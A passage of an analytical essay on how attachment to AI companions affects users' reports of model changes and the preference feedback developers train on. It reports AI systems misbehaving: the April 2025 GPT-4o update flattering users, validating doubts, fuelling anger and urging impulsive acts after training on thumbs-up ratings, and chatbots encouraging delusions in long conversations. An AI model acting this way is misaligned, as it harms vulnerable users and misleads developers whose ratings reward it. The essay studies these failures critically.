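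Finally, people may rate a model lower because someone else chose it for them. The 2026 experiments on emotional support found the AI's support better only for those who had chosen the AI, although they may have chosen it because it suited them. Lai's analysis of #Keep4o looked at the language of protest and didn't test how people judged the quality of replies. If resentment at losing a choice lowers ratings, it should also lower those from users who feel no attachment, and ratings should recover once people can choose again.

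### What would a direct test look like?

The four-week trial comes closest to testing whether attachment biases judgements, because it randomly varied the AI's warmth and measured both attachment and perceived helpfulness. Warmth increased attachment but not perceived helpfulness, which is modest evidence that a mild attachment needn't inflate judgements of usefulness. The trial provides little evidence about someone who has talked to the same companion for hours a day over a year.

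*Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalised models affect people over time, uses a questionnaire to measure how close people feel to the chatbot, how competent and useful they found it, and whether they would act on its advice. Answers like these can show whether closeness and perceived competence rise together. But both would also rise if the chatbot gave better advice as it learned more about the person, so a test of bias needs an independent check of the quality of its replies.

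Researchers could borrow a method from the imagined-dispute experiments. Cheng and colleagues gave participants identical replies but told some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. Participants who believed a person had written the replies rated them 0.64 points higher for quality and 1.09 points higher for integrity, a difference caused by the label alone.

To apply this to attachment, researchers could ask long-term users to look for mistakes in replies, some of which contain known errors. For each reply, half of the users would see their own companion's name and half would see an unfamiliar model's name. If users missed more errors under their companion's name, and the most attached users missed the most, that would be good evidence that attachment distorts factual judgement. Users could separately say which reply they would rather receive, so that researchers didn't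 count a taste for the companion's style as a mistake.

That design would still not show whether attachment caused the errors or whether less critical people become more attached. De Freitas suggests ways to raise attachment experimentally, such as personalisation, repeated interaction and having the user and the AI confide in each other. Randomly assigning participants to these would show whether attachment causes the errors. However, researchers would be deliberately attaching people to a product and later taking it away, which limits how strong a bond they could ethically create.

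### When is a preference a mistake?

Preferring to work with a warm model over a cold one isn't an error. People choose human collaborators partly for their manner, and a pleasant manner can be useful. In the four-week trial, people were slightly more comfortable sharing personal information with the warm versions, and an adviser who knows more about a problem may give better advice.

A preference for one model leads to an error when it changes a user's answer to a factual question. For example, a user who says that GPT-4o gave more accurate advice about medication could be wrong, and a pharmacist could check. No test of the model could refute a user who says "I'd rather talk to GPT-4o", because that is only a preference. Many complaints combine preferences with factual claims. A user might complain that a new model writes worse fiction, which is partly a matter of taste, and that it forgets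 the characters' names, which can be checked.

Quality ratings also combine enjoyment and correctness. A participant who gives a flattering reply six out of seven may mean that it was enjoyable, correct, or both. The experiments on sycophancy are therefore better evidence of error where participants judged who was in the right or how biased the chatbot was than where they rated quality.

A reasonable preference can also depend on a false assumption. If a warm model gives more wrong answers, a user who knows this may still choose it for company, but a user who assumes it is just as accurate might choose differently after learning that it isn't. Ibrahim and colleagues found that accuracy fell less, and less consistently, when they asked models to be warm through a system prompt instead of training them to be warm. They don't claim that every way of making a model warm reduces its accuracy.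 Developers may be able to offer both, so that users don't have to choose between warmth and accuracy.

Users' preferences are harder to weigh when the product helped create them. In the trial, using a warm version for a month raised people's interest in future AI companionship by about six points. Many ordinary tastes also develop through exposure, so this doesn't make the preference illegitimate. But the effect weakens the argument that a developer should make its models warmer simply because existing users ask for it.

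*Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* argues that the practical benefits of irrationally believing that a chatbot is conscious may sometimes outweigh the drawbacks. A false belief of this kind could therefore leave a user better off, but a developer who treated that user's report as evidence about the model would still be misled.

People who aren't attached make these errors too. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy affected people regardless of age, personality or familiarity with AI, although in one experiment it influenced those with a favourable attitude to AI more. Rathje and colleagues' participants mistook agreement for fairness after one short conversation. Developers therefore have good reason to check any user's factual claims, but so far little evidence for trusting attached users' claims less than other people's.

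## How can a real change be told from an imagined one?

When a user says an AI has changed, the model may have changed, some other part of the product may have changed, or nothing may have changed. Attached users have more reason than others to make such claims. How strong their claims are as evidence depends on how well they can tell a changed AI from an unchanged one and on how readily they complain.

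### Hits, false alarms and thresholds

*Signal detection theory* separates these two abilities. Engineers developed it for radar, where an operator had to decide whether a faint mark on the screen was an aircraft or noise, and psychologists later applied it to human judgement in general.

A user's report of a change is a *hit* if the change is real and a *false alarm* if it isn't. The theory assumes that an AI seems a little strange to its user every week, and that how strange it seems varies because replies and moods vary. The AI seems stranger on average in weeks with a real change, but it still seems stranger in some weeks without a change than in some weeks with one. The user's *threshold* is how strange the AI must seem before they report a change.

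*Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the averages for changed and unchanged weeks, measured in standard deviations. If impressions follow a bell curve of the same width in both kinds of week, then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A d′ of zero means that the user is guessing.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that real changes occur in 10% of weeks. Ordinary users report 30% of real changes and complain in 5% of unchanged weeks. Attached users report 80% of real changes and complain in 40% of unchanged weeks. Over 1,000 weeks, one typical user from each group would produce these results.

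| | Ordinary user | Attached user |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 30 of 100 changed weeks | 80 of 100 changed weeks |
| False alarms | 45 of 900 unchanged weeks | 360 of 900 unchanged weeks |
| d′ | −0.52 − (−1.64) = 1.12 | 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09 |
| Reports that are right | 30 of 75 (40%) | 80 of 440 (18%) |
| Silent weeks that hide a real change | 70 of 925 (8%) | 20 of 560 (4%) |

The two users are almost equally good at telling changed weeks from unchanged ones, but the attached user has a much lower threshold for reporting a change, and so catches 50 more real changes and raises 315 more false alarms. A developer who acted on every report would waste more time on the attached user's, but ignoring them would mean losing the person more likely to notice a real change. A week without a report from the attached user is also better evidence that the model has not changed.

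A report of a change is also more likely to be right when changes are common. If the AI changed in half of all weeks, 86% of the ordinary user's reports and 67% of the attached user's would be right. The same complaint is therefore more credible in the week of a release than in a month without one.

Adding up reports from many users also helps. Among 100 attached users, about 40 would complain in a week when the model hadn't changed and about 80 in a week when it had, so a developer who knows the normal rate could easily see the difference. But this works only if users judge independently, and one widely read complaint that the model has got worse can make all of them more likely to report a change.

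Nobody seems to have measured these rates in attached users. Attachment could lower their sensitivity as well as their threshold, through the biases already discussed, but months of experience could instead raise their sensitivity.

### When users were right

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that Anthropic traced the complaints to three overlapping faults in the systems that run its models. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another corrupted the text as the model produced it. The third came from a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip.

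The routing fault began on August 5 and at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change on August 29 made it far more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of them. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a condensed copy of Anthropic's account, adds that about 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server. The routing was "sticky", so someone whose request went to the wrong server would probably keep getting that server for follow-up messages. One user could therefore get repeated bad responses while a colleague saw nothing wrong, and both of their reports would be accurate.

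Anthropic's own tests missed the decline. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*). Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. In its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped it find the faults.

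The complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 followed a similar course. At first Anthropic had trouble distinguishing them from the normal variation in feedback. The bug that discarded Claude's earlier reasoning had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. The bug probably also explained separate complaints that usage limits were running out too quickly, which users had no obvious reason to connect with Claude's forgetfulness. Anthropic credits the people who sent reports through its feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples.

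These cases show that users can catch faults that a developer's tests miss. We can't tell from them how often users are right, because companies have more reason to publish an investigation that found a fault than one that found nothing. Most of the cases concern programmers, and nobody recorded how attached the complainants were.

### When nobody could find the change

In autumn 2025, users increasingly complained about Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, although neither staff use nor the main product statistics showed a decline. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team investigated and found no single large fault that would explain a steady deterioration.

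The team did find smaller problems. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a summary, and the team confirmed that performance fell as these summaries accumulated. Over time, more sessions were growing long enough to be summarized, and people were connecting more outside tools.

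Someone whose project grows for three months can therefore get worse answers from a model that stays the same. The decline is real, but it comes partly from how the person now uses the product. A companion user with a very long chat could have the same problem and conclude that the companion had changed.

OpenAI's finding of no large fault may have been incomplete. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, an account by the user johnzfitch, describes a fault that shipped on October 1, 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings. The fault came from a security step that ran before the program started. johnzfitch reported the cause on January 8, 2026, and lists a fix the next day. The account doesn't establish how many of the autumn's complaints this fault explains.

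Other reports remain unconfirmed. In the forum post *ChatGPT Is Breaking Across Multiple Systems*, a user describes a sudden decline in GPT-5.6 Sol and says that ordinary chats behave very differently from ChatGPT Work on the same account. The user suspects that ChatGPT is passing requests to a weaker model but admits being unable to verify this. A simpler explanation may be that the two products were running different versions of the same model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) says that from August 6 ChatGPT ran a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, while Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July version under the same name.

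Complaints can also continue after a fault is fixed. *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* reports that people on X and Reddit still described Anthropic's Opus 4.7 as "nerfed", meaning deliberately weakened, after the company had withdrawn the instruction that hurt its coding. Perhaps other faults remained, or the first episode had made people quicker to complain. The site's evidence is thin and includes a post with 1,582 views.

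No published case appears to prove that a widely reported decline was entirely imaginary. To prove it, a developer would have to rule out changes to the weights, instructions, filters, memory, routing and hardware. The Claude faults show how easily a developer can miss such a change. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that coping with model updates was one of six main themes on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, but they classified what members wrote and had no record of what the developers changed.

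Still, chance alone must produce many false alarms. Suppose a model gives a cold reply one time in ten, at random. If a million people each send it three messages today, about a thousand of them will get three cold replies in a row. They will see what looks like a sudden change of character, without any bias on their part, and those who post about it will find others reporting the same thing.

### Changed behaviour and lost ability

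A model can change without getting worse. The best-known dispute about this began in July 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. In one test, the share of prime numbers that GPT-4 correctly identified as prime fell from about 98% to 2%. Many people took this as proof that the model had got worse.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that the researchers had tested only prime numbers. When other numbers were included, the March version called almost every number prime and the June version called almost none prime, so neither could do the task. The study had also found that much less of the June version's code would run as supplied, but this was largely because the model now put formatting marks around it. The tests showed a large change in the model's behaviour but gave little evidence of a change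 in its ability.

This history is still a useful warning about how to read a before-and-after test, but it is less reassuring for users. A program that needed plain code would have stopped working in June, whatever GPT-4 was capable of. A companion's manner is also part of its behaviour, so a user who complains that it has gone cold isn't claiming that it has lost ability.

### What outsiders can detect now

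Researchers can now detect very small changes in a model without seeing its weights. At the lowest randomness setting, a model usually begins its reply to a given prompt with the same word every time. For a few prompts, however, two opening words are almost exactly tied, and the model sometimes starts with one and sometimes with the other. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie, so that only one of the words still appears. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses such prompts to monitor models for changes.

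They first tried the method on open models that they had altered themselves. When they altered a model with a single step of extra training, the method gave it a higher score than the unaltered model about 87% of the time. By the same measure, the imaginary users with a d′ of 1.1 would reach about 78%.

The researchers then watched 53 endpoints, each a model as served by one provider, for 23 days. They sent a handful of prompts a day and compared the opening words of the replies with a reference set of 50 replies per prompt. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if the difference was small for at least four days and then large for at least four. Eight endpoints changed. One of these changes matched an entry in Together AI's public change log, where the provider said it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger model.

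In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin and colleagues describe another sensitive method, which uses the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. Only some providers disclose these probabilities. They write that third parties leave most such services unmonitored because earlier methods cost too much. For example, a project called DailyBench repeatedly ran standard tests on five models but stopped after 40 days because of the cost. Chauvin and colleagues' method would cost about 52 cents a year to check one endpoint every hour, though most of the endpoints in their study were cheap.

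These alarms show only that something changed, not whether the replies became colder, less accurate or different in a way a human reader would notice. They also monitor only the API, so they would miss a new filter or a lost memory in a companion app.

### GPT-4o and GPT-5 without their names

Blind comparisons test whether people notice and mind a difference between models when they don't know which one they are reading. Surge AI, which sells human evaluations to AI developers, ran one after GPT-5's launch. Its 490 paid evaluators held 850 personal conversations, such as venting or asking for sensitive advice. Each time, they saw replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5, labelled only A and B in random order. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and called the other 9% a tie.

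Surge AI describes this as a clear preference for GPT-4o, but a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in eight if people had no preference. The evaluators did notice differences in style. They found some sycophancy in 9% of GPT-4o's replies and 2% of GPT-5's, and more often found GPT-4o the more emotionally intelligent of the two. They marked more than half of both models' replies as robotic.

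A public website produced a slightly different result. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* reports that a slight majority of the people who posted their scores had preferred GPT-5. Those people chose to take the test and to post their scores, and VentureBeat gives no totals. The site's creator also told both models to keep replies short and unformatted, because otherwise it was too easy to tell which was which, but this removed some of the expansive style that GPT-4o's admirers liked.

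In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), expert raters scored GPT-4o's answers to 50 real requests for advice slightly above GPT-5's on almost every quality except sycophancy. When they ranked the answers overall, the two models came out about equal.

None of these studies recorded whether anyone was attached to GPT-4o. Their results suggest that a person could prefer it without being attached, since many strangers did. Newer models don't always win such comparisons. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), people tended to prefer GPT-3.5's conversation to GPT-4o's, apparently because GPT-4o, though a more capable successor, was wordier and less engaging. But the near-even results count against the claim that GPT-5 was obviously worse at personal conversation.

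Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested the complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. They sent the same scripted messages to GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, using 14 distressing or intimate scenarios, and scored 2,100 replies. Average empathy scores were almost identical, at 8.73 out of 10 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but more likely to give advice best left to professionals. They conclude that users had noticed a real change but mislabelled it as a loss of empathy.

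That conclusion goes too far. An AI judge run by one author's company did the scoring, and nobody had yet compared its scores with clinicians' ratings. The scores were close to the maximum, which left little room for differences to show. GPT-5-mini is also a smaller model than GPT-5, which people were protesting. The study is better evidence that models can get the same empathy score while handling a crisis differently.

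### How to settle a complaint

Suppose a user reports that their AI companion has been colder since Tuesday. The developer can start with the change log, if it covers instructions, filters, memory and routing as well as models. In ChatGPT, for example, safety routing may have sent some of the user's messages to another model. An entry for Tuesday makes the report more credible, though the timing could be a coincidence. If nobody recorded server faults, an empty log is only weak evidence that nothing changed.

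Next, the developer sends the same messages, with the same history and settings, to the new version and a fixed copy of last week's version. It has to repeat this many times, because any difference between two single replies would mostly be due to chance. If only the new version is often cold, the developer can restore one part of the old system at a time until the warmth returns. Anthropic did something similar in 2026, when it removed lines from Claude Code's instructions and found that one was hurting its coding.

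If the dispute is about something harder to count than refusals, people can compare replies in pairs without knowing which version wrote them. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of how AI companions should use memory, shows how to set this up. It hid all labels, put each version first in exactly half of the pairs, and let judges answer that they could not tell the difference. The judges were two AI models, GPT-6 Pro and Fable 5.1. On the same 400 pairs, GPT-6 Pro gave that answer for 42% and Fable 5.1 for 21%, so judges can evidently have different thresholds for reporting a difference.

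A test of a user's complaint that a model has changed should include some pairs of replies from the same version. If the user says "different" for 16 of 20 pairs from different versions but only 8 of 20 from the same version, they can detect some difference between the versions. If they say "different" for 16 of 20 in both cases, they can't, at least from those replies. The same test could show whether attached users have a lower threshold for reporting a change, lower sensitivity to one, or both.

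Users can do little of this themselves. Apps rarely let them choose last week's version, and the API lacks the app's instructions and memories. Once a company has completely retired a model, nobody outside the company can rerun it. A developer can make later disputes easier to settle by first giving a change to some randomly chosen users and comparing their complaints with everyone else's. Since the 2026 faults, Anthropic has promised to gradually release changes that might make Claude less capable.

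### What short tests miss

A short test can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault occurs at random in one session in 400, a test of 200 sessions has about a 60% chance of missing it. Someone who opens ten sessions a day for six months is almost certain to encounter it, but will also see many more coincidences, so long experience produces reports of both real and imagined changes.

Other changes appear only at certain points in a conversation. One of Keeman and Keeman's scripts follows a lonely retiree who comes to depend on the AI. All the models scored 10 for crisis detection on the first message, when there was no crisis to detect, but by the eighth GPT-4o had fallen to 4.0 while GPT-5-mini stayed close to 10. A test of opening replies would have missed this difference. In another script, a 17-year-old discloses self-harm. GPT-4o averaged a moderate 6.8 over the whole conversation but only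 3.6 on the second and third messages, so the overall average understates how poorly it did at that point.

Even ten messages are few compared with a year's worth. Surge AI's evaluators wrote new prompts and had no shared history with either model. They could judge which reply was warmer, but they couldn't notice that a companion had stopped using a nickname or now comforted someone in a way that had never helped them. A developer testing complaints like these would need the old model and the user's own saved conversations, with permission to replay them.

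## What does attachment do to the feedback developers rely on?

Most users never write to a developer about a change in a model. Far more press a thumbs-up button, pick one of two replies or come back the next day. Developers collect these signals, called *preference feedback*, from millions of people and use them to train models and choose which version to release. Someone who talks to an AI companion for hours a day can supply much more of this feedback than someone who asks for a recipe once a week.

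### From a thumbs-up to a new model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company used feedback in reinforcement learning at the time. Several *reward signals* together determined each reply's score. One signal might track whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it.

What the model learns depends on how much weight each signal carries. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a frank reply scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal carries 80% of the weight, the frank reply scores higher overall, at 0.80 to 0.66. If the two signals carry equal weight, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.65.

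OpenAI then reviews each candidate model by running fixed tests of ability, chat performance and safety, and by having experienced staff talk to it in what they call "vibe checks". Finally, it runs an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and looking at their ratings, their choices between replies and how they use the product.

GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to training on user feedback. According to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, ChatGPT showed people pairs of replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on this method did little better on internal tests of science and reasoning, and some staff had warned that overusing the method could make the model unsafe. But users liked the model, so engineers kept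 using the method for later updates.

### How a flattering update passed its tests

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over April 24 and 25, 2025. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

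The model generally did well on the fixed tests, and people in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but it had no release test for sycophancy and hadn't explicitly made it part of the staff's hands-on testing. Some of those testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable test results over the testers' impressions.

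Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, give more detail from interviews with over 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many versions of the update and A/B tested a handful. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of one version, HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Staff set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. If these accounts are right, the testers' warning was more specific than "slightly off" suggests.

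Once everyone had HH, users exposed the problem within a weekend. ChatGPT told one person, who was mocking it, that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

People in the A/B test liked a model that the public ridiculed, perhaps because one flattering reply is pleasant but a weekend of them, along with screenshots of strangers getting the same praise, makes the praise meaningless. This would fit OpenAI's first explanation, published that Tuesday, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI didn't separate attached users' ratings from everyone else's in either of its accounts, so attachment may have had little to do with the difference.

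The version that OpenAI restored, called GG, was also sycophantic. Altman admitted that "the last couple of" updates were, but going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG dated from late March, and no comparable protest had forced OpenAI to withdraw it. Public complaints seem to have worked better against a sudden jump in flattery than against a gradual increase.

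Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, so OpenAI could have had one much earlier.

### Return visits as a measure of success

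Return visits may seem a better guide to what people value than the press of a button, because coming back takes more commitment. An OpenAI spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". By April 2025, the share of people returning each day or week had become an important measure for the product team.

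People also keep using things they feel unable to give up. In the four-week trial described earlier, some participants increasingly wanted to keep using the AI even as they enjoyed it less. In a month-long OpenAI and MIT study of 981 people, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have contributed to this, or unhappy people may turn to ChatGPT more often, but either way a rise in daily use can include people who are doing badly.

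A count of daily users also gives more weight to frequent visitors. Someone who comes every day adds one to each day's count, while someone who comes once a week adds an average of one seventh. Turning one weekly visitor into a daily one therefore raises the average count as much as attracting six new weekly visitors.

OpenAI still had reasons to pursue these numbers after the April incident. In October 2025, Nick Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that aimed to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* describes a later call from Altman for "better use of user signals". A company can pursue both aims without repeating its mistake, but doing so gives its staff a reason to explain away a warning like the one about HH.

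### How 5% of users can decide the result

An invented example shows how much a small group can affect feedback. A developer with 10,000 users wants to know whether they prefer a warmer version of its model. Attached users make up only 5% of them, but each gives ten times as many ratings as any other user. Attached users prefer the warmer version 90% of the time, compared with 45% for other users.

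| | Attached users | Other users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Ratings | 5,000 | 9,500 | 14,500 |
| Ratings for the warmer version | 4,500 | 4,275 | 8,775 (60.5%) |
| People who would choose it | 450 | 4,275 | 4,725 (47.3%) |

Attached users supply 34% of the ratings, and the warmer version wins by a clear margin even though most people would prefer not to have it. A developer that also trained its next model on these ratings would push that model toward more warmth.

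The obvious remedy is to count each person once, by giving each of an attached user's ratings a tenth of the weight. The warmer version then loses, with 47.3%.

Counting each rater once works only because everyone in the example rates something. If nobody rates more than once, but 60% of attached users give a rating and only 6% of other users do, it changes nothing, and the warmer version again gets 60.5%. To correct this, the developer has to ask a random sample of users, or give more weight to ratings from the kinds of users who rarely rate. The second method assumes that users who didn't rate would have answered like similar users who did, which may be wrong.

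Equal weighting also can't correct a bias that most people share. If other users preferred the warmer version 55% of the time, about 57% of people would choose it even when every vote counted equally. The experiments on sycophancy make this a realistic worry, because people with no attachment to an AI rated flattering advice more highly. The April update may have been such a case, and a fairer count would then have produced the same winner.

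A fair count also gives every vote the same weight, however much is at stake for each person. A version that slightly pleases 99 people but encourages one person's delusions wins by 99 votes to one.

Releasing a product can also change what most users prefer, by making more of them attached to it. If the developer released the warmer version anyway and the share of attached users grew from 5% to 12%, 50.4% of users would then prefer it. The developer could truthfully say that it was giving most people what they wanted, but only because its earlier decision had helped to create that majority.

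### Harm that arrives as praise

In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of odd emails from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT, saying it understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. The senders were delighted with the chatbot, but their emails were a sign that something was wrong with it.

OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But someone who believes that ChatGPT has revealed a secret to them may press thumbs-up, so a harmful change can improve a model's ratings. Other people may recognise a problem but not report it, because they want to protect a companion or fear that the company will restrict it in response. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how often it happens.

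If users don't report a harm, the developer has to look for it. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The two reporters later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT.

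Users can also make the opposite error and report a protection as damage. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat after a teenager's suicide. Poonsiriwong and colleagues consider the ban much needed, but note that several users called it "absolute hell". Their distress was real, and developers should take it seriously when deciding how to introduce such a rule. But in the developer's data, a protection that people hate produces the same low ratings, cancelled subscriptions and drop in visits as a serious fault would.

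### When ChatGPT began switching models

ChatGPT's safety routing set off a dispute of this kind. On September 2, 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI argued that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, follow safety guidelines more consistently.

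On September 27, users on X reported that ChatGPT was already switching models. Turley confirmed the next day that OpenAI had started testing the system, but said it applied to "sensitive and emotional topics", which cover far more than acute distress. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that people couldn't turn the routing off and quotes one user's complaint about "silent overrides".

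Lex (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, examined 48 exchanges, many of them with a persona called Nexus. When the user asked ChatGPT to "distil that last reply", the chosen model, GPT-5, answered. When the user wrote "That's amazing, Nexus" and made the same request, a model labelled gpt-5-chat-safety answered. Technical data attached to the replies recorded the switch, which is good evidence that it happened.

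The evidence for why it happened is weaker. Lex concludes that the router was policing relationships with personas, but a badly tuned detector for distress could produce the same pattern. The two requests also came at different points in a conversation, and one pair can't establish a rule. The word "undisclosed" in Lex's title is only partly fair, since OpenAI had announced its plan more than three weeks earlier. But it hadn't told users that the test had begun, described its real scope, or marked the affected replies.

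Users were therefore right about the facts, and their complaint about disclosure was fair. People who had chosen a model, and in many cases paid for that choice, were getting answers from another without notice. The lack of notice also left room for other explanations. In the forum thread *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, a user insists that ChatGPT was rerouting ordinary prompts to save resources.

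Whether the routing made people worse off is a separate question. By November, some replies carried the label "retried with 5.1 thinking mini", but users were still angry when OpenAI held a question session on Reddit. The session drew more than 1,200 comments, many of them objecting to the router. According to The Decoder, people said it reacted to venting about work or to fictional violence in Dungeons & Dragons. The Decoder also notes that this forum attracts unusually engaged users, whereas OpenAI designed the router for the general public, most of whom never choose a model.

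Even a good router would produce many such complaints, because few users are at risk. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is 1,500 in a million. Suppose a router catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. For every million users, it would reroute 1,350 who were at risk and 9,985 who weren't, so almost nine in ten of those rerouted could truthfully say it had made a mistake. The people it helped might never know that it had, and would have little reason to post about it.

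Those mistakes still do harm, especially to attached users, for whom each switch can feel like an interruption by a stranger. Whether the routing is worth that harm depends on how much it helps the people at risk. In tests on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI released on October 3 than from GPT-4o. That supports moving such conversations away from GPT-4o, but the tests compared two models, and the router was already in use before the October version came out. The tests also don't show that a stricter reply helps someone who was only complaining about their boss.

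### What long users can see

A developer that discounted feedback from its most devoted users because of their attachment would lose some of its best evidence about how its model behaves, since these users can encounter faults that short tests miss. For example, after the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

Heavy users are also the people most exposed to any harm that builds up slowly, and they had the worst outcomes in the study by OpenAI and MIT. If developers give heavy users' reports less weight because those users report so often, they will listen least to the group with the most at stake. Counting each person once shows which version most people would pick, but developers also need to know how a version affects those who use it most.

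The April incident supports this view to some extent. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's most vocal users hated HH. Nobody recorded how attached these users were, but they clearly cared about the product, and they rejected a model that the A/B test had favoured. The staff who found HH too flattering also knew ChatGPT's manner unusually well. In both groups, people's descriptions of what bothered them were a better guide to the problem than totals of ratings and return visits.

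Some effects aren't visible in any single conversation. A person might mention giving up a hobby in March, cancelling plans with friends in May and sleeping badly in June, and each chat would look harmless. OpenAI has recognised this problem for the most serious risks. In 2026 it described "safety summaries", which are short notes about worrying things a user said earlier. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

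A long-term user may be the only person able to notice a slow change, but also the least inclined to see it as harm. People who have recently cut down or stopped using the product would be useful to ask, because they have the same experience and less reason to defend it, but a developer that surveys only active users won't reach them.

### How to use the reports without counting them as votes

OpenAI has a sensible way of handling complaints about factual errors. When people flag an error in ChatGPT, the company can put the conversation, with identifying details removed, into a test for later models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes checking whether a new model repeats the flagged error or makes any others. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated flagged errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5. The user's report determines what the company tests, but it makes no difference how many people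 complained or how strongly they felt.

Developers could treat complaints about a model's manner in the same way. If a user reports that a companion encouraged them to skip work, the developer can save the exchange with the user's permission, rerun it as it would for any reported change, and ask reviewers who don't know the user whether the replies were harmful. One well-described case is enough to start this process, and the outcome doesn't depend on how many angry messages users send about, for example, a safety filter.

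It also helps to ask what happened separately from what the person wants. A developer can check its records to see whether a reply came from the model the person selected. Those records can't settle whether to remove the router, and people shouldn't automatically get their way on that because they were right about which model replied.

When a developer does want to know what people prefer, it can break down the results by how much people use the product. In the invented example, the overall score of 60.5% combines scores of 90% and 45% from two groups. A developer that saw this split might offer two styles instead of giving everyone the same one. OpenAI has moved in this direction by letting people choose personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". However, people drawn to flattery can then choose the most flattering setting, so the developer has to hold every setting to the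 same safety standard.

After the April incident, OpenAI also planned an optional "alpha" phase, in which interested users would try some models before release. These volunteers are likely to be enthusiasts. They may be very good at finding faults, but their ratings would be a poor guide to what other people want, and treating those ratings as votes could make the problem of the 5% worse.

The developer's commitment to let behaviour problems block a release is more important, because no weighting of preferences can make a harmful model safe. That commitment only works if the developer has a test that doesn't depend on whether users are happy.

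### Tests for emotional reliance

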